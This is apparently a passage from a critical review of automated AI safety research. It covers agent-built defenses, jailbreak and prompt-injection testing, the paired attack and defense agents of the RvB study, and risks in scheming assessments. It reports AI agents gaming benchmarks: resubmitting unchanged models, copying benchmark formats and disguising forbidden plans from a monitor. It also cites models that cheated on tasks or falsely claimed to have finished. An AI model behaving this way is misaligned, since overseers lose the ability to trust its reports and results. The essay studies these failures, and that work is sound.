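The results on jailbreaks and prompt injection also give little evidence of how the model would hold up against a determined attacker. The jailbreak score came from known kinds of attack, including stored prompts that PAIR and GCG had produced earlier, so no attack was adapted to the retrained model. Petri comes closer to an adaptive attack because the auditing model invents a new disguise for each harmful request. But its conversations lasted at most five turns, while the search by Nasr and colleagues used up to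 800 queries per scenario.

Another check was meant to exclude methods that damaged a model's general abilities. It rejected a method only if the confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's interval. With 200 to 300 questions per test, a drop usually had to exceed about 11 to 13 percentage points to fail the check. Every method passed, even though scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse but can't show that abilities are unchanged.

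### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 human researchers to propose methods for seven of the ten problems. The researchers averaged 2.5 years of experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. After an average of 6.4 hours of searching, the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems.

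The agents could improve their ideas over roughly 150 attempts, while the humans never saw a score and couldn't revise theirs. Taking the best of 150 noisy scores also inflates the agents' result. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of 5 points, the highest score would typically be about 13 points too high. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and don't treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for having people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine those methods.

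The choice of averages makes the agents' lead over the humans look larger. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and the humans 20 percent. The agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their ideas. When Anthropic compares the best agent method with the best human one, the agents' method is only 20 percent better.

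The agents did about as well in 30 runs where they chose their own direction as in 30 runs that began from a researcher's proposal. Still, they mostly improved on published methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their proposals involved training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a technique based on a 2023 paper. In an earlier project, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues also claimed that agents had outperformed people, in research on training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one.

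A second monitoring model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, or 2.4 percent. In 26 cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score. In others, it imitated a benchmark's format in its training data or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of these attempts became the reported method. But the 2.4 percent includes only the cheating the monitor caught. Anthropic also warns that the monitor may not work on future models, because their reasoning may reveal their intentions less openly.

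In a final experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution had closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released. Sonnet optimized the Petri score directly, so Petri no longer served as an independent check. The result shows that a weaker model can raise a stronger model's Petri score, but it is much weaker evidence that the Sonnet-trained Opus is almost as safe as the released one.

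The study's first version was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The revised title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, meaning those that people already know how to measure. The revised abstract says that the methods "largely" preserved general abilities, while the original left out the qualifier. In an early passage, the revision replaces the contrast between "an objective benchmark" and "a fallible human" with one between benchmarks or evaluations specified in advance and open-ended human judgment. These corrections are sensible, since people choose and build the benchmarks too. Chen and colleagues add that some failures have no benchmark because they are too new or too rare, and that they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

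### Errors that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) examines what happens when agents move on to work that no benchmark can score. It considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps to study whether the next, more capable generation is safe. The research ends in an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new model isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). The paper argues that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if the research agents themselves aren't scheming.

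Research tasks can be crisp or fuzzy. A crisp task has clear criteria for success, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, though people can still judge some fuzzy tasks well, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. The danger comes from fuzzy tasks that people systematically misjudge. One example is deciding what a laboratory honesty test implies about a powerful model's behavior in the real world, where nobody can check the answer by giving the model a chance to cause a catastrophe.

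If developers train agents on human approval, the agents learn to avoid only the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell that it is in a test. Reviewers would also have far more work to check and less time for each piece.

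Even correct studies can add up to a wrong assessment. Suppose ten papers each report a result that is twice as likely if a model is safe as if it is scheming. Starting from even odds, ten independent results would lower the probability of scheming to 1 in 1,025, or about 0.1 percent. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave. If there is still a 10 percent chance that the theory is wrong, and the papers would then be worthless, the probability is

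$$0.9\times\frac{1}{1025}+0.1\times\frac{1}{2}\approx 5.1\%.$$

The risk is about 50 times higher than in the simple calculation, although no paper contains a mistake. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because the agents share weights, training data and training methods.

In most sciences, later experiments eventually expose errors. In the plan Bowkis and colleagues describe, an overconfident assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. Agents would therefore have to judge fuzzy questions well the first time. Possible remedies are to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over, or to split a hard judgment into parts that people can check, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. Bowkis and colleagues consider neither ready, because nobody can directly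 measure whether the skill carried over, and existing debate methods don't handle connected evidence well.

They argue mainly from how training and review work, and give no measurement showing that agents leave more undetected errors than people do. They cite the developers' reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 percent of impossible coding tasks and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed in 29 percent of samples to have finished, but they say people can still catch many such errors fairly easily.

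### Which parts apply to robustness and unlearning

Much of the work on defenses involves questions with clear answers. For example, a program can check whether an altered image stays within the allowed amount of change and fools the classifier, however the attacker found it. Deciding whether to accept a defense requires judgment about whether the attacks were varied and strong enough, whether the threat model resembles real attackers, and whether a drop in test scores means the model has lost the knowledge it was meant to unlearn.

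The argument about concentrated errors applies to AI agents that build defenses. When a developer keeps revising a defense until a set of attacks fails, any remaining flaw is one those attacks miss. Human researchers produced masked gradients this way. Agents can make many more revisions, so they may produce such flaws faster.

An equally familiar problem is treating related evidence as independent. If a defense masks its gradients, ten failed attacks that all follow the gradient are little more evidence of robustness than one. In unlearning, an agent writing a safety report might count RMU's success against two methods of reading answers from a model's activations as two separate results, even though the noise RMU adds to those activations could have defeated both.

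Learning from mistakes works only in some cases. When someone breaks a published image defense, the main consequence is that a paper is wrong, and other researchers learn from it. A company can also repair a filter after a jailbreak, though the jailbreak may already have caused some harm. But if a developer releases an open-weight model based on an agent's report that its dangerous knowledge is gone, and the report is wrong, the developer can't recall the copies.

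### Paired attack and defense agents

A developer can pair a defense agent with an attack agent that looks for a new weakness after every change, so the attacks change as the defense improves. Adversarial training works this way and produced the most durable defenses for images. Agents could extend the idea to filters, software and whole systems, where the attacker can read a report or try a new strategy as well as follow a gradient.

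In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built two pairs of attack and defense agents. In one experiment, the attack agent probed a pharmacy management website that had ten selected vulnerabilities and wrote a report on each weakness it found. The defense agent used the reports to change the code. A repair counted only if the attack failed and the website still worked. After five rounds, the defense success rate was 90 percent.

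The attacker's reports seem to have made the repairs more precise. A comparison system of cooperating agents with no opponent stopped attacks by damaging the website in up to 60 percent of cases. The paired agents caused no such damage and used 18 percent fewer tokens. However, with only ten cases, a 90 percent success rate is compatible with a true rate of about 56 percent on similar vulnerabilities. Both agents also ran on the same model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, so they may have missed the same flaws. The score covered only the selected vulnerabilities.

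The other experiment paired an automated jailbreaker with a filter for Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a model Huang and colleagues chose because its own safeguards were weak. The jailbreaker used DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-32B, and the filter used GPT-4o-mini, so the two sides didn't share a model. For each harmful request, the jailbreaker could try up to three strategies with ten attempts each. After every round, the defense agent studied the successful attacks and added rules to the filter.

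The filter stopped none of the requests at first and 45 percent by the fourth round. Successful attacks went from taking 1.5 attempts on average to about 11. The filter also got better at stopping attacks from earlier rounds, and it rarely blocked harmless prompts. This is progress against an attacker that kept adapting, but 55 percent of the requests still succeeded within 30 attempts.

Huang and colleagues also tested the first and last versions of the filter on prompts from four outside benchmarks. On JailbreakBench, the defense success rate rose from 96 to 99 percent. They conclude that the agent learned "more fundamental and robust principles of defense", but a gain of three prompts in a hundred is weak evidence for that. The initial 96 percent is more revealing, because the same filter stopped none of the adaptive attacker's requests. The prompts weren't identical, but the difference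 shows that a high score on stored prompts can be a poor measure of how well a filter withstands attack.

Pairing a defense agent with an attack agent therefore helps most if a different attacker runs the final test. Once the defense agent has spent many rounds responding to one attacker, that attacker's failures are no longer independent evidence that the defense works. A developer could reserve a second attack agent, built on a different model and using different methods, and withhold its results from the defense agent until the end.

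### Cheap attacks and machine-checked proofs

Automation is also cheap, which strengthens the case for it. Huang and colleagues estimate that their four rounds of jailbreaking and repair would have cost about $11 at commercial prices. Attacks on image defenses in AutoAdvExBench cost at most $3.74 each in 2025, so running one on all 100 candidates in the earlier example would have cost less than $400. By comparison, Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour. A developer can now afford to attack every candidate and discard many bad ones before publishing, although surviving these attacks is only a minimum requirement.

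The benefit depends on the share of flaws the attack agent misses, which developers can partly measure. Bowkis and colleagues suggest an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team tries to find them with AI help. A developer could similarly plant known flaws in defenses and count how many the attack agent finds. This would reveal a weak attack agent, but a good result would be less conclusive because flaws that survive many rounds of revision may be harder to find than planted ones.

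Agents could also work on proofs. Language models have produced convincing but invalid proofs, so a human reader's approval isn't enough. However, a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. Even if an agent submits a million attempts, the checker will reject every invalid proof unless it has a bug. This nearly eliminates the selection problem for the exact theorem the agent was asked to prove.

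The agent's score should be certified accuracy on new labeled images, because maximizing the certified radius alone could produce a classifier that gives every image the same answer. Certified accuracy is also a much safer target than accuracy under attack, which an agent can raise by making attacks fail without making the classifier more robust. If the certificates are valid, raising certified accuracy improves the classifier's guaranteed robustness on those images. So far, this works only for small changes to images and similar inputs, not for open-ended text.
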